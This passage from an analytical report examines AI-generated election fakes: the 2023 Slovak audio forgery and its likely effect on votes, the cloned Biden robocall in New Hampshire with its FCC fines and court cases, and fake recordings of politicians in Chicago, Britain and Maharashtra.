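The total of 130,000 also excludes the more than 13,000 users who saw Harabin's Telegram post and the unknown number of people who received the video in private groups or by chain email, sometimes with a transcript. The figure may therefore be too high for Facebook and Instagram but too low for the country as a whole.

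The higher estimate appears in The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023). Tomas Krissak of Gerulata Technologies, a Slovak company that tracks disinformation, said that "hundreds of thousands" had heard the clip and that it became a major talking point. He had found it spreading on Telegram channels that usually supported Fico's party. The article gives no count or method, so nobody can check the estimate.

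Public data can't show how widely the video spread. A search with CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for tracking public posts, found only about 20 posts about it, including some that debunked it. CrowdTangle did not cover ordinary personal profiles, where most of the sharing took place. Milo's centre estimated more than 5,000 reshares across platforms, and Milo said his staff could see only the tip of the iceberg.

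130,000 people would equal 3% of Slovakia's 4.39 million registered voters. If "hundreds of thousands" means 300,000, the figure would be 7%.

### Why it might have mattered

A week before the recording appeared, 30% of voters were still undecided, according to The Dial. Many Slovaks were also ready to believe in electoral fraud, which the recording appeared to prove. In a survey by CEDMO, a Central European research network on disinformation, 54% feared such fraud. Smer and Republika had both campaigned on the subject.

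The recording also had recognisable backers. Harabin had led the Supreme Court and Marček had sat in parliament, so some of their followers presumably trusted them more than an anonymous account. Tódová at first thought the recording was too absurd for anyone to believe, but friends then told her that their university-educated colleagues believed it and were sharing it.

The fake could have had an effect without converting PS supporters. Veronika Hincová Frankovská of Demagog suggested to The Times that it might have motivated PS's opponents to vote. Ján Hargaš, who dealt with disinformation for PS, similarly said that the beer-price clip drove people to the polls to stop the supposed increase. Turnout was 68.5%, the highest in 21 years. That is consistent with the fakes mobilising voters, but a bitter contest between two very different parties could have produced the same turnout without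 them.

*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper by Afifi on the research repository Zenodo, makes the fullest argument for mobilisation. It asserts that the fake played a key role in energising disenchanted voters. However, the paper's description calls its analysis speculative and hypothetical because the necessary data were not available in early 2024, and the paper does not measure the fake's effect on turnout.

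A later CEDMO survey, of 2,117 people in October 2023, found that Smer voters were more likely than the general population to encounter false stories, trust them and pass them on. The survey tested other stories, not this recording. If the pattern held for the recording, its most receptive listeners mostly supported Smer already. The recording could have made them more likely to vote, but it could have drawn few of them away from PS.

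### Why the exit polls misled people

The exit polls made the result look like a sudden reversal. Dunya News' *Progressive Slovakia leading in election, exit polls show* gives the figures from the two polling agencies, Focus and Median. The official results are in the state election commission's minutes, *Zápisnica Štátnej komisie pre voľby a kontrolu financovania politických strán* (2023).

| | PS | Smer | PS lead |
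|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Focus exit poll | 23.5% | 21.9% | +1.6 points |
| Median exit poll | 20.0% | 19.1% | +0.9 points |
| Official result | 18.0% | 22.9% | −5.0 points |

But an exit poll can't show that people changed their minds before voting, because pollsters interview them afterwards. Anyone whom the recording turned from PS to Smer on Thursday would have voted for Smer on Saturday, and an accurate exit poll would have counted them as a Smer voter. The difference between the exit polls and the result is therefore polling error, however many votes the recording changed.

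The error was also too large to be due to chance. Median questioned 16,805 voters, according to The Slovak Spectator. With a random sample of that size, the standard error of the gap between the parties would be about half a point, and Median's figure was off by nearly six points.

Tomas Valasek, a vice-president of PS, told The Times that many Fico supporters expected a rigged election, thought the pollsters were part of the conspiracy and refused to talk to them. *Polls by Focus, Ako, NMS and Ipsos were relatively accurare* (Dohnal, 2023) likewise reports that all the agencies underestimated Smer, apparently because some of its anti-system voters would not answer pollsters.

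Refusals by Smer voters could explain more of the error in Median's exit poll than in Focus's. If only Smer voters refused, every other party's share would rise in proportion. Enough refusals to cut Smer to Median's figure of 19.1% would lift PS to 18.9%, which accounts for about four-fifths of Median's error on the gap between the two parties. Refusals account for only a fifth of Focus's error, because Focus overstated PS by more than five points and understated Smer by only one. Focus must have had another problem, such as PS voters who were unusually willing to take part.

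Polls from before 28 September would be a better baseline. Dohnal, citing an analysis by the daily Sme, describes them as relatively accurate, although they also underestimated Smer's support. A late swing and people refusing to answer pollsters could each account for part of that error. Slovak law bans polling during the pre-election silence, so there is no later poll to help separate the two.

### Other explanations for Smer's win

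PS did not think the fakes had caused its defeat. Valasek said the party's analysis suggested that it had been better than its rivals at winning over undecided voters in the final days. This assessment is more credible because a losing party has some incentive to blame a forgery. But The Times printed no figures from the analysis, and PS could have won most late deciders and still lost some because of the recording.

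Smer may also have gained late votes from potential Republika voters. Dębiec (2023), in *Parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, argues that Fico drew them away by increasingly presenting the election as a choice between Smer and PS. Recent polls had shown Republika entering parliament, but it received 4.75%, just below the 5% minimum. PS also attracted tactical votes from people who wanted to stop Fico.

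Voters gave mostly domestic reasons for their choices. Tucker (2023), in *The 2023 Slovak elections will likely impact … Slovakia*, quotes the political scientist Tim Haughton on an exit poll in which voters mentioned strong leadership, order, economic difficulties and prosperity. Haughton, Cutts and Rybář (2025), in *A Narrow Path to Victory*, examined a survey they commissioned for the days after the vote. They found a receptive audience for Smer's message of strong and effective leadership and for its policies aimed at particular groups. They also point to the chaos of the previous government, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

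These findings show that Smer had plenty of ordinary ways to win votes. They can't rule out that the recording also helped, because a voter who lost faith in Šimečka after hearing it might say in a survey that they wanted a strong leader.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, conclude that it is reductive to call this the first election swung by deepfakes. They describe more than a decade of pro-Kremlin messaging, a widespread cultural affinity with Russia, growing fatigue with the war and very little confidence in institutions. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election.

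They do not say the recording had no effect. They criticise researchers who play down misinformation on the grounds that few people appear to consume it. Private messaging hides much of the audience, they argue, and a small group can have disproportionate influence. They also think the usual worry about politicians dismissing real recordings as fake overlooks the opposite danger, that politicians will share a fake and claim to believe it.

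Their account explains why a party like Smer could do well, but we can't use such slow-moving conditions to determine whether a late clip added 500 votes or 50,000. We can at least use the official results to work out how many votes it would have needed to add to change the outcome.

### How many votes the recording would have had to change

Smer received 681,017 votes and PS 533,136, a lead of 147,881. Suppose that PS would have finished first without the recording. If it worked by turning PS supporters into Smer voters, at least 73,941 of them, just over half the lead, must have switched:

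**73,941 ÷ 130,000 = 57%**

**73,941 ÷ 300,000 = 25%**

These are shares of everyone reached, including children, non-voters and people who already supported Smer. Only people who would otherwise have voted for PS could make this switch. In the imagined election without the recording, PS would have had about 607,000 votes, or 14% of registered voters. If the audience was a cross-section of registered voters, a reach of 130,000 would include about 18,000 PS supporters, and a reach of 300,000 about 41,000. Even if the recording had made all of them switch to Smer, PS would still have finished second without it.

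A representative audience would have to number about 530,000 to include 73,941 PS supporters, and the recording would have to convert all of those supporters. The real audience probably had a smaller share of PS supporters, because much of the sharing was among followers of pro-Kremlin politicians.

To change the winner through abstention, the recording would have had to keep 147,882 PS supporters from voting, twice as many as it would have had to switch to Smer. That is more than the lower estimate of the recording's reach and 49% of the higher one.

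The same number applies if the recording worked by bringing out Smer supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home. This is less implausible, because the recording circulated among people likely to favour Smer. But the recording would still have to account for more than one in five of Smer's votes, and turnout without it would have been about 65% instead of 68.5%.

A mixture of the three would explain little of Smer's lead. At the top of the ranges used earlier for an imaginary country, a clip changes the votes of 2% of the people it reaches. That is 2,600 votes for a reach of 130,000 and 6,000 for a reach of 300,000. If all 6,000 were direct switches, each changing the lead by two votes, they would account for 12,000 votes, or 8% of the lead.

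These calculations make it very unlikely that the recording decided which party came first. They don't cover the beer-price clip, for which nobody has published a comparable count. But even if the two fakes together had reached a million people, the same 2% would be 20,000 changed votes, little more than a quarter of the number needed.

### What coalition bargaining adds

First place did not guarantee power, because 23% of the vote is far from a majority. Tucker notes that the party that came first in Slovakia's 1998 election ended up outside the government. In 2023 Fico formed a coalition with Hlas, a party led by his former deputy, and the nationalist SNS. According to Fondation Robert Schuman, the three parties had 42, 27 and 10 seats, a total of 79 in a 150-seat parliament where a majority is 76.

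Fico's majority was more fragile than Smer's lead over PS. If about 49,000 of Smer's voters had chosen PS instead, the coalition would have won 75 seats under Slovakia's seat formula, one short of a majority. Smaller changes could have mattered at the 5% threshold, which was 148,395 votes. SNS cleared it by 18,600 votes, and Republika missed it by 7,296.

If SNS had not entered parliament, the other parties would have shared its seats, and Smer and Hlas would have had about 73 between them. If Republika had entered, it would have taken seats from all the other parties, and Smer, Hlas and SNS together would also have had about 73. In either case, Fico would have needed another partner.

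The table shows how many voters the recording would have had to move to produce the actual result in each respect.

| What the recording would have had to do | Voters needed | Share of 130,000 | Share of 300,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Put Smer ahead of PS by switching votes | 73,941 | 57% | 25% |
| Put Smer ahead of PS through abstention or mobilisation alone | 147,882 | 114% | 49% |
| Give Fico's coalition its majority by switching PS voters to Smer | about 49,000 | 38% | 16% |
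| Lift SNS over the threshold with voters from other parties | 18,601 | 14% | 6% |
| Keep Republika out by moving its voters to Smer | 7,296 | 6% | 2% |

The last possibility is the hardest to rule out, since a recording that reached 300,000 people and changed the votes of 2% of them would have changed 6,000 votes. By making PS look dangerous, the fake might have persuaded some Republika supporters to vote for PS's strongest opponent, as Fico was already urging them to do. But nearly all the changed votes would have had to come from this small party. Dohnal also reports that pollsters had correctly measured both Republika's decline and SNS's growth, so neither trend depended on the recording, which appeared after polling had stopped.

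Even the loss of Fico's majority would not have put Šimečka in office. Dębiec thought that no stable government was possible without Hlas, whose leader, Peter Pellegrini, had been moving closer to Smer and away from PS since the last debates. Haughton and colleagues also treat Hlas's choice as essential to Fico's return, along with SNS crossing the electoral threshold. The recording could have affected Hlas's choice by influencing Pellegrini or the party's negotiators, but no public evidence suggests that it did.

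## The cloned Biden robocall in New Hampshire in 2024

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats received a robocall, an automated call that plays a recording. In it, a clone of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The fake spread by telephone and left better records than the Slovak recording of four months earlier, whose listeners nobody could count.

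Biden was not on the ballot. At his request, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) had stripped New Hampshire of its early place in the party's calendar. The state held its primary early anyway, and Biden's supporters asked voters to write in his name.

### The message and the people behind it

The cloned Biden voice complained that Republicans were urging Democrats and independents to take part in their primary, and called this "a bunch of malarkey", using one of the president's favourite words. It then said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election", although people who vote in a primary can still vote in November. It also said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump.

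Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. Fortune (2024) reported that he had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers, on ballot access, but that he said he acted alone. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, later obtained his emails and the companies' records. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined Kramer, reconstructs what he did.

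At 8:57 on Saturday morning, Kramer emailed the script to Paul Carpenter, a street magician from New Orleans who was familiar with AI tools. Carpenter used ElevenLabs' software and sent back two versions of the recording 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

Kramer then sent the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters to Voice Broadcasting, a company that calls lists of phone numbers and plays recorded messages. Voice Broadcasting placed the calls using Life Corporation's equipment; the two companies were under the same ownership. Lingo Telecom put many of the calls onto the public telephone network.

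The calls displayed a false caller number, a practice known as spoofing. The number was the mobile of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party and treasurer of a group promoting the Biden write-in. Kramer had found it in campaign finance filings, and told investigators that people were more likely to answer a local call. Voice Broadcasting also added a sentence, in a different voice, telling listeners to call Sullivan's number if they wanted the calls to stop.

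### How many calls went out

David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, told a Senate hearing in written testimony that between 5,000 and 25,000 Democratic voters had received the call (Scanlan, 2024). An early news report, Vermont Public's *NH attorney general, FCC trace AI robocalls impersonating Biden back to Texas* (2024), put the number at roughly 20,000. These figures don't measure the same thing as those in the FCC's files.

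| Figure | Origin | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Kramer's interview with investigators | People he said he had sent the call to |
| 9,581 | Life Corporation's answer to an FCC subpoena | Calls placed |
| About 20,000 | Vermont Public | People reached, with no method given |
| About 25,000 | Kramer's request to Voice Broadcasting | Calls he planned |

The company's figure of 9,581 calls is the most reliable. It is far below the number planned, apparently because the calls stopped early. Kramer asked for them to start at 6:15 pm and expected them to finish by 8:45, but the last one went out at 7:12. That is 168 calls a minute for 57 minutes, and at the same pace Voice Broadcasting would have made about 25,000 by 8:45. The FCC's order does not explain why the calls stopped.

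The original audience was probably smaller than the 9,581 calls placed, since some presumably failed or went unheard. Kramer wanted the message to play both to people who picked up and to answering machines, but the FCC does not say how many of each it reached, or how many people listened to the end. Many more people heard the recording later in news reports that described it as fake.

### From the first complaint to Kramer's admission

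Sullivan found out about the calls almost immediately, because recipients started ringing her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 21 January, about 6:17 pm | A man rings Sullivan about a political call from her number |
| 7:12 pm | Voice Broadcasting places the last call |
| By about 8 pm | Sullivan has received ten more calls; she returns one, and a woman tells her that President Biden had phoned |
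| Monday 22 January, 9:11 am | Sullivan emails a complaint to the state attorney general's office |
| 10:28 am | Kramer texts Carpenter a link to a news story about the calls |
| Later on Monday | The White House confirms that the recording is fake |
| Tuesday 23 January | New Hampshire votes |
| 6 February | Officials publicly trace the calls to Life Corporation and Lingo |
| 23 February | Carpenter tells NBC News that he made the recording for Kramer |
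| 26 February | Kramer admits responsibility |

The attorney general also issued a statement on the Monday, according to Georgetown University's Free Speech Project. Scanlan gave interviews denouncing the call and assuring people that their primary votes would count, according to the New Hampshire Secretary of State's *NH 2025 NASS IDEAS Award Submission* (2025). The office wrote this account for an award application, but the FCC also found that news coverage began almost at once.

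Reporters therefore had the story within about 16 hours of the first complaint to Sullivan. AFP had debunked the Slovak recording in less than ten hours, but New Hampshire, unlike Slovakia, had no election silence to stop broadcasters from repeating the warning, and the national press was already in the state. A phone call is also harder to pass on than a video. Once the dialling stopped on Sunday evening, the fake could reach few new listeners except through voicemail. The warnings kept spreading until the vote, so Kramer's call came too early to fit Chesney and Citron's election-eve scenario.

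### Did the call keep anyone at home?

Roughly 124,000 people voted in the Democratic primary. About 79,000 wrote in Biden, and about 24,000 chose Phillips, who came second. The number of calls equaled 8% of turnout and 12% of Biden's vote.

If every one of the 9,581 calls had kept a Biden supporter at home, they would have lowered his share of the vote from about 66% to the 64% he received. The robocall could hardly have changed the winner, since its message was aimed at Biden's supporters and he still won easily.

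Kramer cited Biden's wide margin to argue that he had not suppressed turnout at all, but Biden could have won easily even if a few hundred people had stayed home. Scanlan more cautiously said it was hard to know whether the call had stopped anyone from voting, and noted that turnout was a record for a Democratic primary with an incumbent president running. But there have been few such primaries, and the write-in campaign may have brought out far more voters than the call kept away.

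If the call changed the votes of 2% of the people it reached, the top of the ranges used earlier, it would have affected 192 people, or 0.15% of turnout. To detect their absence from the statewide total, we would need to know what turnout would have been without the call to within about 200 people. Bad weather or a livelier Republican contest could easily shift turnout by more than that. Small effects are similarly hard to detect in polls.

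Testimony from recipients is more direct evidence. The Associated Press' *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025) reported that the witnesses all said under cross-examination that the call had not deterred them from voting. None had believed that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November. Three other recipients sued Kramer, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) records that all three recognised the fake and voted.

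These people are probably not typical. Someone who spots a fake is more likely to report it than someone who believes it, and the plaintiffs' own lawyers argued that the three saw through a convincing recording only because they were experienced voters. The woman who told Sullivan that Biden had phoned may well have believed it. There were also very few witnesses. The Associated Press report mentions the first half dozen, and even if the call had kept 39% of its listeners at home, there would have been a chance of about 5% that six listeners chosen at random all voted.

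On the other hand, the people on Kramer's list were probably hard to deter from voting. Its file name refers to Democratic voters in the February 2020 presidential primary, so most of those he targeted had presumably voted in a primary before.

A better test might be possible, because election officials record who voted. If the list held about 25,000 names and Voice Broadcasting dialled them in random order, the roughly 15,400 people it never called would form a natural comparison group. With turnout of about 50%, a gap of 1.3 percentage points between the two groups would be distinguishable from chance. That gap would mean about 120 fewer voters among the people called, too few to detect in the statewide total. The test would be less reliable if the company had worked through the list by town or surname. Apparently nobody has published such a comparison.

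### The FCC's ruling and the fines

On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. This law already restricted calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's consent, so its wording already covered the Biden message, which was prerecorded. The ruling removed any doubt that the law also covered voice clones. FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel said it allowed state attorneys general to pursue the people behind such calls and seek damages.

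The FCC fined Kramer under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits misleading caller information sent with intent to defraud or cause harm. It found that he had intended to trick people out of voting and to burden Sullivan with pointless calls. Unlike ordinary fraud, a violation of this law does not require a victim who acted on the lie, so the FCC did not need to show that anyone had stayed home.

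It set the fine at $1,000 a call, then doubled the rate because it judged the misconduct intentional, egregious and substantially harmful. Staff had verified the false number on a sample of 3,000 calls:

**3,000 × $1,000 × 2 = $6,000,000**

A fine at the same rate for all 9,581 calls would have been $19.2 million. Kramer did not contest the penalty, which the FCC issued in September 2024, but he has refused to pay it.

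The FCC also sought $2 million from Lingo. The company settled for $1 million in August 2024, WBUR (2024) reported, and agreed to stricter checks on its customers and on caller ID.

### Why a jury acquitted Kramer

State prosecutors charged Kramer in May 2024 with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, one pair for each of 13 recipients (New Hampshire Department of Justice, 2024). Eleven counts of each charge went to trial in June 2025. The voter suppression law covers deceptive attempts to deter people from voting, so prosecutors did not have to prove that the call had kept anyone from voting.

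The defence argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary, without the DNC's approval, was not a real election. Kramer's lawyer also said the message didn't tell anyone not to vote. Theodore Bosen, a retired lawyer who had received it, answered, "How else would one take it?" On the impersonation charges, the defence pointed out that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. The judge told jurors that the state had legally held its primary, but did not require them to accept this.

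Kramer testified that he wanted to warn people about AI, and called this his "one good deed this year". He had also told Sullivan that he chose her number because he knew she would alert the police and the media, according to The Business Journal (2025). This fits his story, since a forger who only wanted to suppress votes would have had good reason to avoid her. But Sullivan did not believe him, and his later behaviour is hard to reconcile with a wish to warn the public. He told Carpenter that nobody could trace the calls, and kept quiet for five weeks, until Carpenter named him.

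The jury acquitted him on all 22 counts. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, wrote that jurors had apparently agreed with the defence, but this is an inference from the verdict. The acquittal does not show that the call was harmless, because that was not the issue at trial. It also does not show how a jury would treat the same call before an election that both parties recognised.

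### The civil suit

The three recipients and the League of Women Voters, a group that encourages people to vote, sued Kramer and the phone companies in March 2024. Lingo settled. In the *Consent Judgment* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting acknowledged that the call had the potential to intimidate voters.

Kramer never responded to the suit, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and entered judgment against him in November 2025. Each of the three voters was entitled to $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under state election law. The court tripled these sums to a total of $7,500 per voter because Kramer had acted knowingly. It also banned him from running deceptive and coercive robocall campaigns in any US election, according to *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*,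 an account by Free Speech For People, which helped represent the plaintiffs.

Kramer told reporters he would not pay because a jury had already acquitted him (Insurance Journal (2025)). But the civil claims rested on different laws and required a lower standard of proof. The federal Voting Rights Act, for example, prohibits even unsuccessful attempts to intimidate or coerce voters.

The suit also documented that the League had to write and translate an online alert about the call and train its staff to deal with similar ones, regardless of whether the call kept anyone from voting. In *Plaintiffs' Objections to Magistrate Judge's Report and Recommendation* (2024), lawyers for the League of Women Voters of New Hampshire said this work had taken time and money away from registering voters.

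### How the call influenced policy

Officials could act without evidence that the calls had affected turnout because the relevant laws punished deceptive calls and attempts to deter voters. The FCC also had clear authority. Rosenworcel noted that it had a role because the fake had arrived by phone. In Slovakia, by contrast, the media regulator had asked social media companies to block or label the video.

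Starks (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*, stressed that Kramer had needed only an acquaintance, publicly available software and $150. Regulators who expect others to copy such a cheap attack have reason to respond even if the first attempt fails.

Kramer testified that his actions had probably spurred AI regulation in several states. This claim is also counterfactual, and he had an interest in making it. Minnesota's legislators had already passed their deepfake bill in 2023, and the docket number of the FCC's ruling on AI voices shows that the agency opened the proceeding that same year. The call probably sped up the ruling, but the FCC might well have ruled the same way without it.

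The FCC's 2024 proposals to require callers and political advertisers to disclose their use of AI made less progress. After Trump won that year's election, the agency showed signs of favouring looser regulation, the Associated Press reported. The ruling on AI voices still constrained campaigns before the 2026 midterms. In August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC for permission to call mobile phones with AI-generated voices without prior consent. An FCC spokesperson said the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

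## Fake recordings in other elections, 2023 to 2026

The Slovak recording and the Biden robocall are the most cited election fakes, but there have been many others. *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024), a review for the Atlantic Council think tank, reported that dozens more had emerged during 2024, though its list includes images as well as audio. Reports of fake recordings also came from Nigeria's 2023 presidential race and from the elections in Taiwan and Pakistan in early 2024.

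Three episodes are useful to compare with Slovakia and New Hampshire because the recordings reached the public in very different ways. In Chicago, a newly created account posted a fake recording the day before a vote. In Britain, an anonymous account posted two clips of the opposition leader nine months before a general election. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, a major party published the recordings itself, hours before polling stations opened.

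### A Chicago mayoral candidate and the police

On 27 February 2023, the day before Chicago voted for mayor, a Twitter account called Chicago Lakefront News posted a photograph of the candidate Paul Vallas with a recording of what sounded like his voice. Vallas, a former city budget director, was in a tight four-way race. According to *Advanced A.I. like ChatGPT, DALL-E, and voice-cloning tech* (Kahn, 2023), the voice says that "in my day" a police officer could kill as many as 18 civilians in a career and "no one would bat an eye", then warns that talk of defunding the police will cause lawlessness. The warning is an ordinary political argument and may have made the remark about killings easier to believe.

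The campaign reported the post to Twitter and called it "obviously fake" the same day, according to CBS News' *Vallas campaign condemns deepfake video posted to Twitter* (2023). V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who reviewed the clip for CBS News, thought the audio was "pretty well made". Some Twitter users had already identified it as fake in their replies. Business2Community found it easy to spot because the tone didn't suit the words. Nobody established which software the forger used or who ran the account, which was only a few days old.

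The post disappeared quickly. Kahn writes that the account deleted it, but CBS News reported that Twitter removed the clip and suspended the account. Both put its audience in the thousands, although copies also circulated.

The ranges used earlier for an imaginary country imply that a clip changes the votes of between 0.05% and 2% of the people it reaches. If 5,000 Chicago voters heard this one, it would have changed as few as two or three votes or as many as 100. If the copies reached many more people, both vote counts would be higher.

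Kahn reports that some people apparently believed the recording, but that observers do not think it had much influence on the race. The article gives no evidence for the observers' view. Vallas got through the first round and lost the runoff to Brandon Johnson five weeks later, but neither result shows what effect the clip had.

Jackson and Conroy interviewed and surveyed specialists who thought local elections were more vulnerable than presidential ones, because local newspapers have been closing and fewer reporters are left to expose a fake. Chicago is a weak test of this idea because it is a very large city, and a television station had an investigative reporter on the story within a day. A school board candidate in a small town might have had only their own denial to counter a fake.

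### The Keir Starmer recordings

On 8 October 2023, as the Labour Party's annual conference opened in Liverpool, an anonymous account on X posted what it described as a recording of the party's leader, Keir Starmer, abusing his staff. The voice complains about a tablet and swears at someone, according to The Ferret, a Scottish investigative outlet. The same account posted a second clip, in which the voice asks why the conference has to be in Liverpool every year and says he hates the city.

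The first clip had more than 1.5 million views within three days, according to Full Fact's *No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer supposedly swearing* (2023). The account that posted it had about 3,600 followers, so most of the audience presumably came through other people's posts and X's recommendations. Some of those posts would have called the clip a fake.

Labour sources said the recording was false, as did two Conservative members of parliament, including Tom Tugendhat, the security minister. A rival's denial is usually more convincing than the target's, because the rival stands to gain from the story. But when Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked Tugendhat what the assessment was based on, it received no reply.

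Independent specialists disagreed on how much they could prove. Analyses by the British government and a private company found that the clip was AI-generated, according to Fudzilla's *Faked audio of Labour leader circulated on X* (2023). Experts consulted by The Ferret thought it was probably AI-generated. Mike Russell, an audio producer with more than 25 years' experience, told Full Fact that it was impossible to be certain. Russell found none of the glitches that AI can leave behind, and some tests suggested that the recording was real. But Russell also used cloning software to make extremely realistic samples of Starmer's voice, which suggests that a lack of glitches was no longer strong evidence that a recording was real.

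Full Fact found no evidence that the clip was genuine. It could not determine whether the maker had used AI, ordinary editing or an impersonator, so the clip may be a cheapfake.

The account's history was more useful evidence than the sound of the recording. In August it had claimed to have interviewed Starmer and heard him support the death penalty, which he has consistently opposed. The next day it posted a photograph of a television that seemed to show BBC News covering these remarks. Full Fact checked what the channel had broadcast at the time shown in the photograph and found that the presenters were discussing the growing popularity of chess. This is a good reason not to rely on the account's claim about where the later recording came from, though it doesn't prove that the recording was fake.

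The second clip reappeared on several platforms on the eve of Labour's 2025 conference, which was again in Liverpool, two years after newspapers had widely reported that it was fake. It was now presented as a recording of the prime minister. One post on X had more than 270,000 views and one on TikTok more than 240,000, according to Full Fact's *Debunked Keir Starmer audio reappears ahead of Labour conference in Liverpool*. The time to debunk therefore covers only a clip's first appearance, and people who hear it later may never have seen the original correction.

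Full Fact has also examined suspected audio deepfakes of Wes Streeting, the health secretary, and Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London. Its article *Likely AI deepfake supposedly of Keir Starmer saying he hates Liverpool* reports no evidence that any of these recordings were real.

Labour won the general election of July 2024. If the first clip's 1.5 million views came from 1.5 million different British voters, and it changed the votes of 2% of them, it would have changed 30,000 votes, an average of 46 in each of the 650 constituencies. With the lower figure of 0.05%, it would have changed 750 votes, or about one per constituency. Repeat plays and listeners abroad would reduce these numbers, and any change of mind would have had to last nine months. Nobody appears to have surveyed listeners about whether they believed the clip.

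### The voice notes in Maharashtra

On 19 November 2024, the day before Maharashtra elected its state assembly, former police officer Ravindranath Patil accused two opposition politicians of funding their campaigns with bitcoins from a 2018 cryptocurrency fraud. They were Supriya Sule, a leader of a faction of the Nationalist Congress Party, and Nana Patole, who led the Congress party in the state. Patil claimed to have received voice notes of the people involved.

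The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governed India and belonged to Maharashtra's ruling alliance, took up the accusation. It began posting four voice notes on its official X account at 10:58 pm, according to *BJP posts fake AI audio clips of Sule and Patole* (Niranjankumar, 2024).

In one, a voice resembling Sule's tells Gaurav Mehta, an employee of an audit firm, to cash in the bitcoins because the election will require a lot of money. In a version of the clip quoted by Logically Facts, the voice says of any inquiries, "once we're in power, we'll handle them". Another clip, five seconds long, seems to be of Patole demanding cash from Amitabh Gupta, a former Pune police commissioner. The other two are conversations between Gupta and Mehta.

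The recordings were somewhat plausible because the 2018 fraud case and all four people were real. Few listeners could have known Mehta's voice, and even a professional fact-checker would have struggled to find samples of it. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, compared the voices of Sule, Patole and Gupta with public interviews and found that none matched, but it reported no such comparison for Mehta.

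BOOM also ran the clips through a detector made by TrueMedia.org. It found substantial evidence of AI in three clips and little in the Patole clip, which BOOM considered too short for a reliable result. A second fact-check, *As Maharashtra Witnesses Political Row Over 'Bitcoin Exposé', Here's What We Found* (Vasudha, 2024), reached the same conclusions. A detector made by the company Hiya gave the two Gupta conversations a 14% and a 4% match with "live human markers". The speaker in one of them also mispronounced common Indian names such as Lakshmi.

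These two fact-checks are not fully independent, because both organisations belong to the Misinformation Combat Alliance and both drew on tests by its Deepfakes Analysis Unit. The unit used detectors from several companies, so the finding doesn't depend on a single program. The evidence that the Patole clip is fake is weaker. It consists of Patole's denial, a comparison by ear and the fact that the clip appeared alongside three fakes.

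### A debunk on polling day

Voting began at 7 am in Maharashtra, eight hours after the BJP's first post, and ended at 6 pm in most places. Alam (2024) published a fact-check at 5:53 pm Indian time (12:23 pm GMT), nearly 19 hours after the first post and seven minutes before most polls closed. BOOM published its findings the same day, possibly before Alam. Its article mentions a BJP press conference held that morning, so it probably appeared after voting had started. Many early voters could have heard the recordings and the denials before any independent analysis was available.

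This case is the closest here to Chesney and Citron's election-eve scenario. The BJP's own account and spokespeople already had a national audience, so the party did not have to wait for the clips to go viral. The Week (2024) reported that Sudhanshu Trivedi, a BJP politician, held a press conference about the allegations. Sambit Patra, a national spokesperson, held the one on the morning of the vote.

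Ajit Pawar, the state's deputy chief minister, was Sule's cousin and had sat in the assembly with Patole. After voting, he told reporters that some people could imitate voices perfectly, but that these voices were Sule's and Patole's, according to Asianet Newsable. Pawar led the rival faction of Sule's party and was allied with the BJP, so his statement can't show whether the clips had convinced him, though an ordinary voter might have taken it as strong testimony from someone who knew them both.

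Sule and Patole both said the recordings were fake. Sule complained to the Election Commission and the cybercrime police, according to Lokmat Times' *Maharashtra Bitcoin Scam*. Patole told reporters that he was a farming man who didn't even understand Bitcoin.

Two federal agencies also acted on polling day. The Enforcement Directorate, which investigates financial crime, searched Mehta's home and questioned him, and the Central Bureau of Investigation summoned him, as PTI's *ED records statement of audit company employee in Bitcoin scam* (2024) describes. The recordings did not necessarily prompt these actions, because the fraud case was years old and Patil's accusation alone gave investigators a reason to question Mehta. The search may have made the recordings seem more credible to people who heard about it before voting.

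The BJP's alliance won the election, and might have won without the voice notes. The fact-checks include no view counts, and there is no published survey of how many voters believed the clips. All three factors in the earlier formula are therefore unknown, so any estimate of how many votes changed would be a guess.

### Nine recordings compared

The table adds the Slovak recording and the Biden robocall to the seven recordings above. It combines the two conversations between Gupta and Mehta, for which the evidence is much the same.

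| Recording and alleged words | Release | First denial | First debunk and its basis | Known reach | Politicians who spread it | Evidence on belief or votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vallas:** police once killed people and nobody cared | Day before the vote | Campaign, same day | Same day; expert review and listeners' replies | Thousands of views | None reported | Some people apparently believed it |
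| **Starmer, first clip:** swears at an aide | Nine months before the election | Labour sources, within three days | Within three days; government and company analyses, though Full Fact could not confirm AI | 1.5 million views | None reported; two rivals called it fake | None |
| **Starmer, second clip:** hates Liverpool | Same conference | No exact time known | October 2023; press reports and expert opinion | Over 510,000 views for two posts in 2025 | None reported | None |
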